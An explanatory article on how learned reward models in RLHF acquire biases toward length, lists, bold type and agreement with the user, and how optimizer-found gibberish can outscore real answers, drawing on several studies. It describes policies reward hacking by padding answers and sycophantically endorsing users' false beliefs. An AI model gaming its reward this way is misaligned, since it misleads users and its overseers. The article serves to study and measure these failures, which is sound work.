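# Inherited biases and off-manifold vulnerabilities in learned reward models

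## How a reward model is trained and used, and two ways it can be wrong

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, meant to predict how much people would prefer that response. Developers use one because human judgement is slow and expensive, and training a chatbot requires scores for far more responses than people could read. They collect a limited number of human comparisons between responses, train the reward model on them, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

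The scores are predictions, and some of them are wrong. These errors matter more in training than in grading finished work, because RLHF trains the language model to produce responses that score highly. It reinforces a response that scores highly by mistake as strongly as one that deserves the same score. Reward hacking occurs when the score rises but what it was meant to measure does not improve or gets worse.

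Two kinds of error make it possible. A reward model can have an inherited bias, meaning it overvalues features that were over-represented in the preferred answers it learned from, such as length, list formatting, a confident tone or agreement with the user. It can also have an off-manifold vulnerability, meaning it gives a high score to text unlike anything in its training data, even gibberish.

### From a labelled pair to a score

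Training starts from preference data, which consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the preferred response in each pair labeled. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), the prompt asks for the date of the official signing of the Declaration of Independence. The preferred response is "The Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776," and the rejected response is "July 4, 1776."

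Such labels do not always come from people comparing two answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses three datasets, and only WebGPT, a set of long answers to open questions, has labels from human annotators. The Stack dataset's labels come from upvotes on the Stack Exchange forums. In RLCD, a set of dialogues, a language model wrote both answers, following instructions designed to make one of them worse.

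To turn labels into scores, nearly everyone uses a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ as

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns a gap in scores into a probability. A gap of 0 means 50%, a gap of 1 means 73%, a gap of 3 means 95%. Training then adjusts the network to make the observed labels as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing, averaged over all pairs with winner y_w and loser y_l,

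loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

Suppose the network initially scores the August answer 0.2 and the July answer 1.2. The gap is −1, which implies a 27% probability for the actual label and a loss of 1.31. Each training step raises the August score and lowers the July score. When the gap reaches +1, the loss is down to 0.31, and the corrections shrink as the gap widens further.

This loss depends only on the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 5 has no meaning by itself.

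A more serious gap is that the loss carries no information about why the winner won. The August answer has the right date, but it is also a complete sentence and, at ten words, more than three times as long as the other answer. A score that rises with accuracy and a score that rises with word count would both fit this pair. Other pairs can separate the two only if the dataset contains enough short correct answers that beat long wrong ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a general property of preference data, arguing that many reward functions explain the same comparisons, whatever the sample size, and that a feature unrelated to quality can look just like one that is related to it.

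Reward models also don't fit their labels especially well. On pairs held back from training, Singhal and colleagues' standard models picked the response labelled as better 61.5% of the time on WebGPT, 70% on Stack and 80% on RLCD. Random guessing would give 50%.

### How a language model is optimized against the score

After training the reward model, developers freeze it and use it to train the language model, which is now called the policy. The fixed version from which the policy starts is the reference policy. Reinforcement learning samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model, and shifts probability toward responses that scored better than expected. Early work most often used an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO).

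If nothing held the policy back, it could drift anywhere the score was high. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π is the policy, π_ref is the reference policy, and the KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π, measured in nats. For a response that is ten times as likely under π as under π_ref, this log ratio is about 2.3 nats. The KL coefficient β is the amount of reward subtracted per nat, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. Singhal and colleagues used β = 0.04 as their standard setting and 0.12 as a strict one, and found that larger values kept training from converging.

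The penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved from its starting point, so it is the same for a move that improves the answers as for one that exploits a mistake in the reward model. It also does nothing to correct the mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues make this point and add that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point when doing so really improves the answers.

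Best-of-n samples n responses from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest score, without training the policy. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.2 nats for n = 64. Eisenstein and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved their policies much further than that. Best-of-n is also limited to returning responses that the reference policy generated.

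### A padded answer and a string of fragments

Singhal and colleagues print one model's answers, before and after PPO, to a user who asked why adults don't roll off the bed. The reference policy answered in one 29-word sentence, crediting muscle memory that keeps the body from moving during sleep. After PPO, the answer ran to about 175 words. It opened with much the same claim, then added that moving in one's sleep is uncomfortable and that falling out of bed could hurt, mentioned medical conditions and medication, and concluded that staying in bed is mostly a matter of choice and comfort. The longer answer is readable, and a hurried reader might prefer it, but it adds almost no information and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with its opening claim about muscle control.

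In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) obtained a response to another request, for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The response consists of repeated strings such as "Enumeration", "Concat" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with punctuation and scraps of several languages, and no reader would pick it. The reward model, which had ranked first on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, scored it +43.75 and a story by GPT-5 +30.63. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap implies odds of about 500,000 to 1 that a person would prefer the gibberish.

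Sequences of randomly chosen tokens (the word pieces that language models read and write) averaged −3.42, and none scored higher than GPT-5's answer, so this reward model does not give nonsense high scores in general. Zhang and colleagues had to search for high-scoring gibberish with an optimizer built for the purpose.

### What "manifold" means, and what replaces it for text

The vocabulary comes from image classification. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels consists of 784 numbers, and almost every combination of them looks like static. Images that a person would recognize as letters fill only a thin region of the possible images, and varying a few properties, such as slant, size and position, is enough to move around inside it. A region like this, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it, is called a manifold. An adversarial example is an image that has been changed too little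 for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether adversarial images stay on the manifold. They needed a dataset whose manifold was known, so they built one from the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by recorded amounts. For each adversarial image, they searched for the closest image their generator could have produced. This was almost always the original letter, which means the attack had moved the image off the manifold at nearly a right angle.

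Stutz and colleagues then attacked the same classifiers by changing the generator's settings instead of the pixels. This produced proper letters that a person would still classify correctly but the classifier got wrong. They call these generalization errors because such images have non-zero probability under the data distribution and could have appeared in any test set. As they enlarged the training set from 250 to 40,000 images, these on-manifold attacks succeeded less often and ordinary test error fell too, while the success rate of pixel attacks barely changed.

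The distinction is worth borrowing because, if reward models behave like these classifiers, more data of the usual kind should reduce errors on ordinary text but not on gibberish. Stutz and colleagues count an altered image as adversarial only if its true class has stayed the same. Likewise, if a longer answer scores higher because it is more informative, the higher score is not an error.

The geometry does not carry over easily to text or to reward models. Even for images, Stutz and colleagues knew the manifold exactly only for their synthetic letters. For handwriting, clothing and faces they had to approximate it with generative models, and some of their "on-manifold" images were, strictly speaking, off it. Text is harder because it is made of discrete tokens, which cannot be changed by a tiny amount as a pixel can. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues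 (2025) note that this makes robustness difficult even to define for language. Reward models add a further difficulty because their accuracy is judged by comparing pairs of responses, so a single bad input is not enough to show whether a model is accurate.

A workable substitute is the probability of the response under the reference policy. Any language model can compute this probability, and the KL penalty already depends on it. Even a good 200-token answer has a total probability of only about 10^(−95) if each token had a one-in-three chance, so a response should be compared, per token, with those the reference policy typically gives to the same prompt. The padded answer about beds is about as probable as those responses, since each of its sentences follows naturally from the one before, while the string of fragments is much less probable.

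This makes "off-manifold" a matter of degree and ties the term to a particular reference policy. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that preference data generally do not come from the reference policy, so a response can be common under the policy but rare in the data used to train the reward model. In the full sense, an off-manifold vulnerability is a high score for a response that is rare both under the policy and in the preference data.

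### Where an error comes from and where it lies

Discussions of reward hacking often merge the question of what in the training produced an error with the question of whether the error concerns text that a language model would ordinarily write. The answers are less closely linked than the examples of the padded answer and the fragments suggest. In those examples, bad labels cause the error on ordinary text, and missing data causes the error on strange text.

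Labels are the most familiar origin. If raters pick longer answers slightly too often, the reward model learns to score length.

Developers build a reward model by adapting a pretrained language model, called the backbone, and the reward model can also inherit biases from it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two reward models that one developer trained from different backbones with the same preference data. The two models scored ordinary text differently. For the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", the one based on Google's Gemma gave its top scores to variants of "Love", and the one based on Meta's Llama to variants of "Freedom". The labels were identical, so the difference cannot have come from them. Christian and colleagues traced it to the probabilities that the pretrained models already assigned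 to such words.

The third origin is the absence of any constraint. No training pair compares "BrowserAnimationModule" with a story, so the loss never pushed its score up or down.

The Declaration of Independence pair shows how ordinary training data can lead to an error on an unusual input. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* describes a test that adds a stock warning that the response may be harmful or misleading to the correct August answer, and a stock assurance that it is helpful and safe to the wrong July answer. In the printed example, the preference flips, though the facts haven't changed. The paper attributes such reversals to features that predict the labels in training but fail under changes that preserve meaning. So the reward model may have learned the cue from perfectly good data, but few policies would add a safety notice to a bare date unprompted.

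### Three tests

Given a suspicious feature, three checks help to place it.

One way to test whether length predicts the preference labels is to ignore the content and always pick the longer answer. Singhal and colleagues found that this rule matches the labels 55.7% of the time on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. A figure above 50% suggests possible bias but does not prove it, because longer answers may be better. Under the stricter condition given by Lamparth and colleagues, a feature is spurious if the expected true quality does not depend on it once the prompt and all the other features are fixed. They concede that preference data alone cannot fully settle which features cause quality, and that length will often count as relevant only because it is correlated with features that matter. The label test cannot be run on the fragments, because no labelled pair contains them.

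**Does the reference policy already produce the feature?** One can check by sampling from the policy to see whether the feature appears and varies. Answer length always varies, while the fragments never appear. Variation matters because optimization works by choosing among the policy's samples. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) formalizes this for agreement with the user. According to the summary in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), the direction of drift follows the covariance between the feature and the learned reward under the starting policy. This covariance is zero for a feature that never varies.

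Reward models trained independently on the same skewed labels should make the same mistake, whereas scores that training left unconstrained should vary with random initialization. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, crossing five pretraining seeds with five fine-tuning seeds. The models performed almost identically on held-out data; the smallest ones averaged 65.8% accuracy on a summarization task, with a standard deviation of 0.3. But they diverged when used for optimization. When each chose the best of 16 responses, two models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more than half the time. The models still shared errors in how they scored length and lists, and averaging their scores did not remove those errors.

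Bukharin and colleagues tested how well such disagreement predicts response quality. They trained two reward models that differed only in random seed, then compared the gap between their scores with a gold reward from a larger reward model, which stood in for true quality. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses and −0.70 on responses produced by an adversarial search. Disagreement is therefore a decent way to detect strange text but almost useless for ranking ordinary responses.

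This third check is the easiest to misread. Two reward models may be only partly independent, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models with a common pretraining seed overrate the same responses. Backbone biases can also cause the opposite confusion by making reward models disagree sharply about ordinary words, as the "Love" and "Freedom" models do.

The three checks can also give conflicting results. In a dialogue task, Eisenstein and colleagues counted answers in list format. Lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses, so a simple count shows no advantage for lists in the labels. After RLHF, roughly half of all answers were lists with three of the five reward models, and also with all five combined. Lists are ordinary text and most of the models shared the error, which suggests an inherited bias, but the label count doesn't support that conclusion.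 Lists may be preferred on some kinds of prompt and rejected on others, or the preference may have come from the backbone. The count can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Extrapolated correlations

Some errors fall between inherited biases and off-manifold vulnerabilities. Suppose a feature correlates with quality over the range that the data cover, and the reward model learns this correlation correctly. Optimization then pushes the feature beyond that range, where no data show the correlation ending, so the score keeps rising while quality does not. This error is an extrapolated correlation. It differs from an inherited bias because the labels are correct, and from the fragments produced by off-manifold errors because the text stays readable.

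Eisenstein and colleagues found a clear case in the summarization of Reddit posts. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, which is reasonable because a very short summary leaves things out. After RLHF against five reward models combined, summaries had doubled in length and were much longer than both the preferred and the rejected examples. Preferred summaries also copied slightly more from the original post than rejected ones did, and after RLHF the longest copied sequence had doubled in length.

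The padded answer about beds is also partly off-manifold. Its individual sentences are ordinary, but it is unusually long, at least for the reference policy on WebGPT, which averaged 100 tokens an answer. After PPO, the policy averaged 230 tokens, with little overlap between the two length distributions. Responses in the preference data averaged 169 tokens.

Reward models tend to extrapolate in the same direction, which weakens the third test here. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that a group of models gives good estimates of uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad examples but underestimates it far from the training data. The models can all extend the same trend beyond the data and therefore agree with each other there. The direction depends on what the reward measures. When the same researchers rewarded summaries for factual consistency with the source, the summaries became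 shorter and dropped their numbers, and every reward model in the group scored them higher for it.

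## How biases in preference labels enter the reward model

The Bradley-Terry loss converts how often a kind of answer wins into a difference in score. The conversion is easiest to follow for a reward model whose only input is which of two answers is longer. Suppose the longer answer wins in a fraction p of the training pairs, and let d be the extra score the model gives it. The average loss is

−p · ln σ(d) − (1 − p) · ln σ(−d),

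which is lowest when σ(d) = p, or

d = ln(p/(1 − p)).

This is the log-odds that the longer answer wins, which is 0 when p is 50%. If the longer answer always wins, the loss has no minimum, so d keeps growing as training continues.

The table applies the formula to the three datasets of Singhal and colleagues. The last column comes from their trained reward models, which take the whole text as input. For each prompt, Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers and computed the correlation between length and reward, then averaged the correlations over prompts.

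| Dataset | Longer answer preferred | Advantage in a length-only model | Correlation of reward with length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.54 | 0.67 |

Optimization can greatly amplify these small advantages. The optimal policy weights responses by exp(r/β), so an advantage of 0.23 at β = 0.04 raises the odds of the longer answer about 300-fold, although a real training run may not get that far.

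The correlations with length are large. WebGPT has the strongest, although it would have the weakest if label imbalance alone explained the dependence on length.

Part of the explanation is that a correlation measures length's share of the variation in scores, not the size of its effect. If the reward is a · length + b · everything else, with both parts standardized and uncorrelated, its correlation with length is a/√(a² + b²). The WebGPT correlation of 0.72 therefore means that everything else affects the scores about as much as length does. On Stack, everything else affects them 1.5 times as much as length. Length can correlate strongly with the WebGPT reward even if its effect is small, because the model learned little else. The model's accuracy of 61.5% is only about six points better than always picking the longer answer.

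RLCD fits this account less well. Its reward model beat the length rule by 17 points, so it had learned much more than length, but its scores still followed length closely. The correlation was 0.62 even after Singhal and colleagues balanced the lengths in the training pairs, so something other than the number of pairs in which the longer response was preferred must have contributed to it.

### Easy features and hard pairs

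To find out what the models were learning, Singhal and colleagues trained them for five epochs (passes through the data) and recorded the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's for every training pair. They averaged this gap over all epochs but the first and called the result the model's confidence on that pair. A large positive value means the model confidently agrees with the label, and a large negative value means it confidently disagrees.

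For most pairs, the difference in reward between the winner and the loser stayed near zero throughout training. The models learned almost nothing that distinguished the two, even after several passes over the labels.

Singhal and colleagues then grouped the pairs by confidence and measured how often the longer answer was preferred in each group. The share rose steadily with confidence. The preferred answer was usually the longer one when the model was confidently right and the shorter one when it was confidently wrong, so the model had usually scored the longer answer higher in both cases. The pattern was clearest on WebGPT.

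The loss suggests why a reward model would learn length sooner than specific facts. It weights each pair's gradient by 1 − σ(gap), where the gap is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's. This weight is 0.5 for every pair when training starts, so a feature has more early influence if it consistently favors the preferred answer across many pairs. Length differs in nearly every pair. Of about 18,000 WebGPT training pairs, about 10,000 favor the longer answer and 8,000 the shorter one, which leaves a net push toward length equal to about 2,000 pairs. Knowing when the Declaration of Independence was signed would help with only a few pairs.

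The reward model's early reliance on length is hard to reverse. When a long, correct answer beats a short, wrong one, the length effect soon produces a reward gap of +1, and the pair's pull on the model's weights drops to 0.27, so the pair contributes much less to learning about correctness. When a short, correct answer wins at a gap of −1, the pull is stronger, at 0.73, but it helps only if the network can find some feature that sets the answer apart. Machine-learning researchers often call a feature like length, which is widely available and learned early, a shortcut.

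This account matches Singhal and colleagues' interpretation that strong length biases are a symptom of models failing to find clear features in most of the data. Their measurements don't prove it, since confidence averaged over later epochs can't show which feature the network learned first. The easy pairs are also not the only source of the bias. When Singhal and colleagues trained new models on about half the data, keeping pairs on which the first model had low confidence, the correlation with length fell only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT and from 0.67 to 0.57 on RLCD.

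Moving from a backbone with 7 billion parameters to one with 13 billion also improved accuracy only slightly. A reward model that the same researchers trained on harmlessness comparisons had a correlation with length of about −0.3, probably because refusing a harmful request takes few words. A preference for length is therefore not built into the method.

### A hundred pairs can be enough

The length results are observational, but Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) deliberately created an imbalance in formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They took 71,600 pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by GPT-4, and removed every sample containing the format under study. Then they added a few pairs in which the two responses were identical except that one had its list or bold type removed. The label always favored the formatted version.

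They tested the resulting reward models on 200 pairs built the same way. Without added data, the model preferred the list in 51% of pairs. Adding roughly 100 list pairs, or 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold type, adding 0.14% raised the rate only from 57.5% to 61%, but adding 0.7% raised it to 88%.

The log-odds formula helps to explain why so few pairs can create a bias. The formatted version wins in every added pair, so the loss keeps falling as its reward advantage grows, without limit. Only the format differs within a pair, so training can increase that advantage only by rewarding the format. The filtered dataset has no lists, so no other pairs counteract this. Ordinary preference data contain lists among both winners and losers, and 100 added pairs would probably matter much less. The experiment shows that a tiny amount of uncontradicted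 data can create a bias, not that any dataset with 0.7% bad labels will produce one.

These win rates show how consistently the score favors a format, but not by how much. When two responses differ in only one feature, a bonus of 0.01 wins the comparison just as a bonus of 10 does.

The untouched model favored bold type in 57.5% of 200 test pairs, even though its training data had no bold text. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that filtering does not fully remove a bias. The bias could come from the backbone, as with the preferences for "Love" and "Freedom", but 57.5% is only about two standard errors above 50%.

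### Tracing a finished model back to its data

The imbalances are milder in datasets that nobody has tampered with. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues counted formats in 700,000 pairs merged from several public collections. Bold type appeared in 2.40% of preferred responses and 1.74% of rejected ones, and lists in 15.0% and 10.8%. Emojis and exclamation marks were slightly more common in the rejected responses. FsfairX, a public reward model trained on this collection, has the same biases. On pairs differing only in format, it scored the bold version higher 95.5% of the time and the list version 68.5%, but the version with emojis only 15% and the one with exclamation marks 28.5%.

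A model's biases match its training data less reliably than this one model suggests. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues also describe Zephyr, a language model trained directly on UltraFeedback preferences without a separate reward model, as consistent with its data. But Zephyr favored exclamation marks in 72% of test pairs, although by the researchers' own count they were slightly less common in UltraFeedback's preferred responses than in the rejected ones.

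Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, examined more closely how biases pass from data to model, using four reward models trained on Skywork, a public collection of preference pairs. In the 2,500 pairs they examined, when only one answer had a list-like structure, the label favored that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the label favored it 54.4% of the time. These are log-odds advantages of 0.64 and 0.18.

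Next they made pairs of answers that isolate one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to add a feature such as jargon, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people judged each of 100 pairs for each of five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. Averaged over the features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people, a slight dislike, and +0.36 for the reward models.

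Again, the size of the label imbalance doesn't predict where the models disagree most with people. The imbalance was larger for structure, but the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs, because people liked structure too. For jargon, the imbalance was slight and the models disagreed with the majority on more than 50% of pairs. The jargon result fits Bharadwaj and colleagues' suggestion that reward models amplify subtle patterns in the data, but the comparison doesn't rule out other sources of the bias, such as the backbones. The evidence that labels can cause such a bias comes from the experiment with added lists.

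### When raters favor agreement

Counting features of the preferred responses can reveal a bias toward length or lists, but it can miss a bias toward agreeing with the user, which depends on the prompt as well. If raters prefer answers that endorse the user's beliefs, a dataset can contain equal numbers of winning answers on both sides of every political question and still teach the reward model to favor agreement.

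Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Take a prompt that implies a false belief, such as a user who is sure that the Declaration of Independence was signed on July 4. Some of the reference policy's responses agree and some correct the mistake. Only comparisons between an agreeing response y₁ and a correcting response y₀ can move one group's scores relative to the other's. They call these mixed pairs. If P(y₁ preferred to y₀) is the probability that a rater picks the agreeing response, their measure of rater bias for the prompt is

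B(x) = average over mixed pairs of ln[P(y₁ preferred to y₀) / (1 − P(y₁ preferred to y₀))].

This is the log-odds from the length example, averaged over many pairs with different probabilities.

Their Theorem 4 covers the ideal case of unlimited data, a reward model that can represent any set of scores, and raters whose choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula for some underlying score. The fitted model then reproduces every probability exactly, so each gap in score equals the log-odds for that pair. Averaged over mixed pairs, the reward for agreeing minus the reward for correcting equals B(x), so the reward favors agreement on average exactly when B(x) is positive.

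The reward can favor correction even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the tenth wins only 1% of the time. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 + 0.1 × (−4.60), or about −0.09, so the reward favors correction because the rare, lopsided losses outweigh the many narrow wins. The paper proves that this can happen at any win rate for agreement below 100%.

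Real preferences need not fit the Bradley-Terry formula. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia construct a case with four responses in which B(x) is +0.32 and the best-fitting reward still favors correction slightly. Theorem 5 limits how far this can go. Let ε be the average error in the model's predicted probabilities on mixed pairs, and suppose that all the true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

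mean reward gap ≥ B(x) − ε/(δ(1 − δ)).

With δ = 0.1 and an average error of two percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22. The reward is then guaranteed to favor agreement if the bias is equivalent to agreement winning at least 56% of the time. With an error of five points, that threshold rises to about 64%. A smaller bias may still tilt the reward toward agreement, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

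Both theorems assume unlimited data, so they do not account for the uneven learning that Singhal and colleagues observed. In the theorems, the reward model passes on the raters' bias, but a model trained on finite data could exaggerate or miss it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia tested public reward models and found that, on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts containing a user's mistake, responses that agreed with the user scored higher on average than responses that corrected the mistake.

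The paper suggests two reasons raters might prefer agreement to truth. An agreeing answer may seem kinder or more supportive, even to a rater who knows it is wrong, or the rater may share the user's mistake. If the second reason is common, the bias should be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the responses, as happens when a chatbot asks its users to choose between two answers. The paper presents this as a conjecture and does not test it.

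### Are the raters wrong?

When a rater has a false belief about a date, it is clear which answer the label should favor. This is less clear with length, because a rater may pick the longer answer for its length alone or because it explains more. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) treats length as a confounder, a nuisance variable that affects the labels and is correlated with the features people care about. The correlation may arise because length and quality have a common cause, or because of how the data were collected, for instance if annotators tend to favor longer text.

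As with the Declaration of Independence pair, the labels can fit either explanation, and more comparisons of the same kind would not show which is correct. If every longer answer in a dataset also contains more information and wins 60% of the time, a reward that adds 0.41 for length fits the labels exactly as well as one that adds 0.41 for information. The two rewards differ only when an optimizer produces an answer that is long but uninformative.

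In real data the overlap is only partial, and a longer answer may contain both added explanation and padding. According to Lamparth and colleagues, separating such influences requires something beyond ordinary comparisons, such as controlled changes to the text, trusted labels of true quality, or an assumption about what stays constant across datasets.

In simulated robot tasks, a learned reward can be checked against the true one, because the experimenter writes the true reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports on reward models trained on 780, 7,140 and 52,326 preferences. At every size, the models predicted held-out preferences well, yet policies optimized against them did far worse under the true reward than policies trained on it directly. In a further set of comparisons, however, the learned reward was badly wrong only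 with the smallest dataset. More data sometimes helps, presumably when it happens to include cases where correlated features vary independently.

The rewritten pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues make the kind of controlled change Lamparth and colleagues have in mind, and the results differ by feature. When structure was isolated, people preferred it more strongly than in the training labels, so raters seem to like structured answers for their own sake. When jargon was isolated, its association with human choices weakened. One explanation is that jargon in ordinary answers accompanies expertise, and raters were rewarding the expertise. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest another, that a feature is more noticeable when nothing else differs. The judges were also different people from the original labelers, and there were only 100 pairs per feature.

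Even a perfect experiment of this type would show only what raters respond to. If raters chose a padded answer over the same answer without the padding, someone would still have to decide whether that choice is a mistake or a legitimate taste for a gentler pace. Checking the facts can help decide this for factual questions, but much of what people ask a chatbot has no such standard.

Another option is to ask raters for their reasons. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) tests this on robot tasks with 200 to 2,000 comparisons. Standard reward models improved only marginally with more comparisons, which the paper attributes to the extra data reinforcing their reliance on spurious features. A model that also learned from a stated reason for each choice kept improving. Unlike a bare label, a stated reason can show whether a rater chose an answer because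 it is longer or because it explains more, provided that raters know and report their real reasons.

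## Length, formatting, confidence and agreement biases measured in reward models

A reward model returns a score without an explanation. To find out which features affect the score, researchers change one feature of an answer, keep the content the same, and score both versions.

Studies differ in how they produce the responses they compare. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues deleted formatting from existing responses. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, added set phrases, such as an expression of doubt. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a language model rewrite each answer, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia had a language model write separate answers under opposite instructions. Results from rewritten answers need more caution because a language model that rewrites a whole answer may also introduce mistakes or alter the tone, whereas deleting bold type leaves every word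 in place.

Win rates do not show how large a bias is, but correctness can provide a yardstick. If a researcher adds a feature to a correct answer and compares it with a wrong one, the gap in reward is

r(correct + feature) − r(wrong) = [r(correct) − r(wrong)] + [r(correct + feature) − r(correct)].

The first bracket is the reward for being right, and the second is the effect of the feature. A reward model that ranked the two answers correctly will switch to the wrong one only if the feature shifts the scores toward the wrong answer by more than the reward for being right. A fall in accuracy therefore measures the share of questions on which the feature outweighs correctness.

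Fein and colleagues measured several biases this way in five public reward models. Three belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and share a training procedure but have different backbones (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B). The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), also has an 8-billion-parameter Llama backbone. The fifth is an older model with a DeBERTa backbone. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the Skywork model with the Llama backbone scored 89.4% and the DeBERTa model 26.4%.

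In one test, Fein and colleagues moved the correct option in multiple-choice questions through positions A to D, which cannot affect its quality, and recorded the accuracy at each position. On grade-school math problems, the standard deviation of accuracy across positions was 27.7 percentage points for DeBERTa and 7.6 for the Skywork Llama model. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, it was 15.0 for DeBERTa and 0.8 for Skywork Llama. When the options appeared in an ordinary sentence, the Skywork Llama model's accuracy on math problems still differed by 24.3 points depending on whether the correct option came first or last.

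### Length

For the length test, Fein and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems. For each problem, they sampled 100 solutions from a small Llama model and kept one correct and one incorrect solution, averaging 171 and 184 words. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should choose the correct solution over the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct solution is the original or the expanded version.

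| Reward model | Correct solution chosen, concise | Correct solution chosen, verbose | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

DeBERTa cannot distinguish right solutions from wrong ones of similar length, so its 83.7% comes almost entirely from favoring longer solutions. The four newer models favor shorter ones. The AllenAI model scored the wrong solution above the concise correct one on 19% of problems, and above the verbose correct one on 44%.

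Fein and colleagues attribute this reversal to the newer models' training data, which developers had curated to remove the preference for long answers. That is plausible, but they didn't test the same model trained without the curation. A small model also wrote the long solutions, following instructions to add explanation and context. If it added mistakes or filler, the solutions deserved a lower score. Fein and colleagues allow a reward model to take length into account, as long as verbosity alone doesn't make a wrong solution win.

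The newer models do not penalize length everywhere. Across the responses in RewardBench 2, reward and length are positively correlated for all five models, with correlations from 0.27 for Skywork-Llama-8B to 0.61 for DeBERTa. These figures pool responses to different prompts, so they can be high even if length makes no difference among answers to the same prompt. This would happen if, for example, one prompt got long answers that all scored well and another got short answers that all scored badly.

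Fein and colleagues measured both kinds of correlation on AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions, with 64 responses to each prompt. The average absolute correlation across the five reward models was 0.32 when pooled and 0.10 within prompts. The within-prompt correlation is the relevant one for best-of-n, which chooses among responses to the same prompt. It was −0.06 for the AllenAI model and between +0.07 and +0.17 for the others.

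Those values are far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found within prompts for their 2023 reward models. Better training explains only part of the difference, since the old DeBERTa model, which had no length correction, also reached only 0.17 on these responses. The prompts and the model that writes the responses evidently matter a lot too.

### Formatting

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues took prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare answers from two chatbots, and had seven language models respond. For each of six features, they selected 200 responses that contained the feature and paired each with a version that had it removed. The table shows how often each evaluator favored the version with the feature, counting a tie as half a win. An evaluator with no preference would score 50%, though with 200 pairs, chance alone could produce a score from about 43% to 57%.

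| Evaluator | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.75 | 86.75 | 80.5 | 87.25 | 88.75 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.25 | 88.75 | 97.25 | 77.75 | 75 | 85 |
| Pairwise Llama-3 model | 97 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.25 | 84.75 | 47.75 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84 | 28 | 38 | 62 | 30.5 |
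| ArmoRM | 98 | 50.5 | 55 | 34.5 | 27 | 28.5 |
| Zephyr | 37.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 72 | 58 | 21 |

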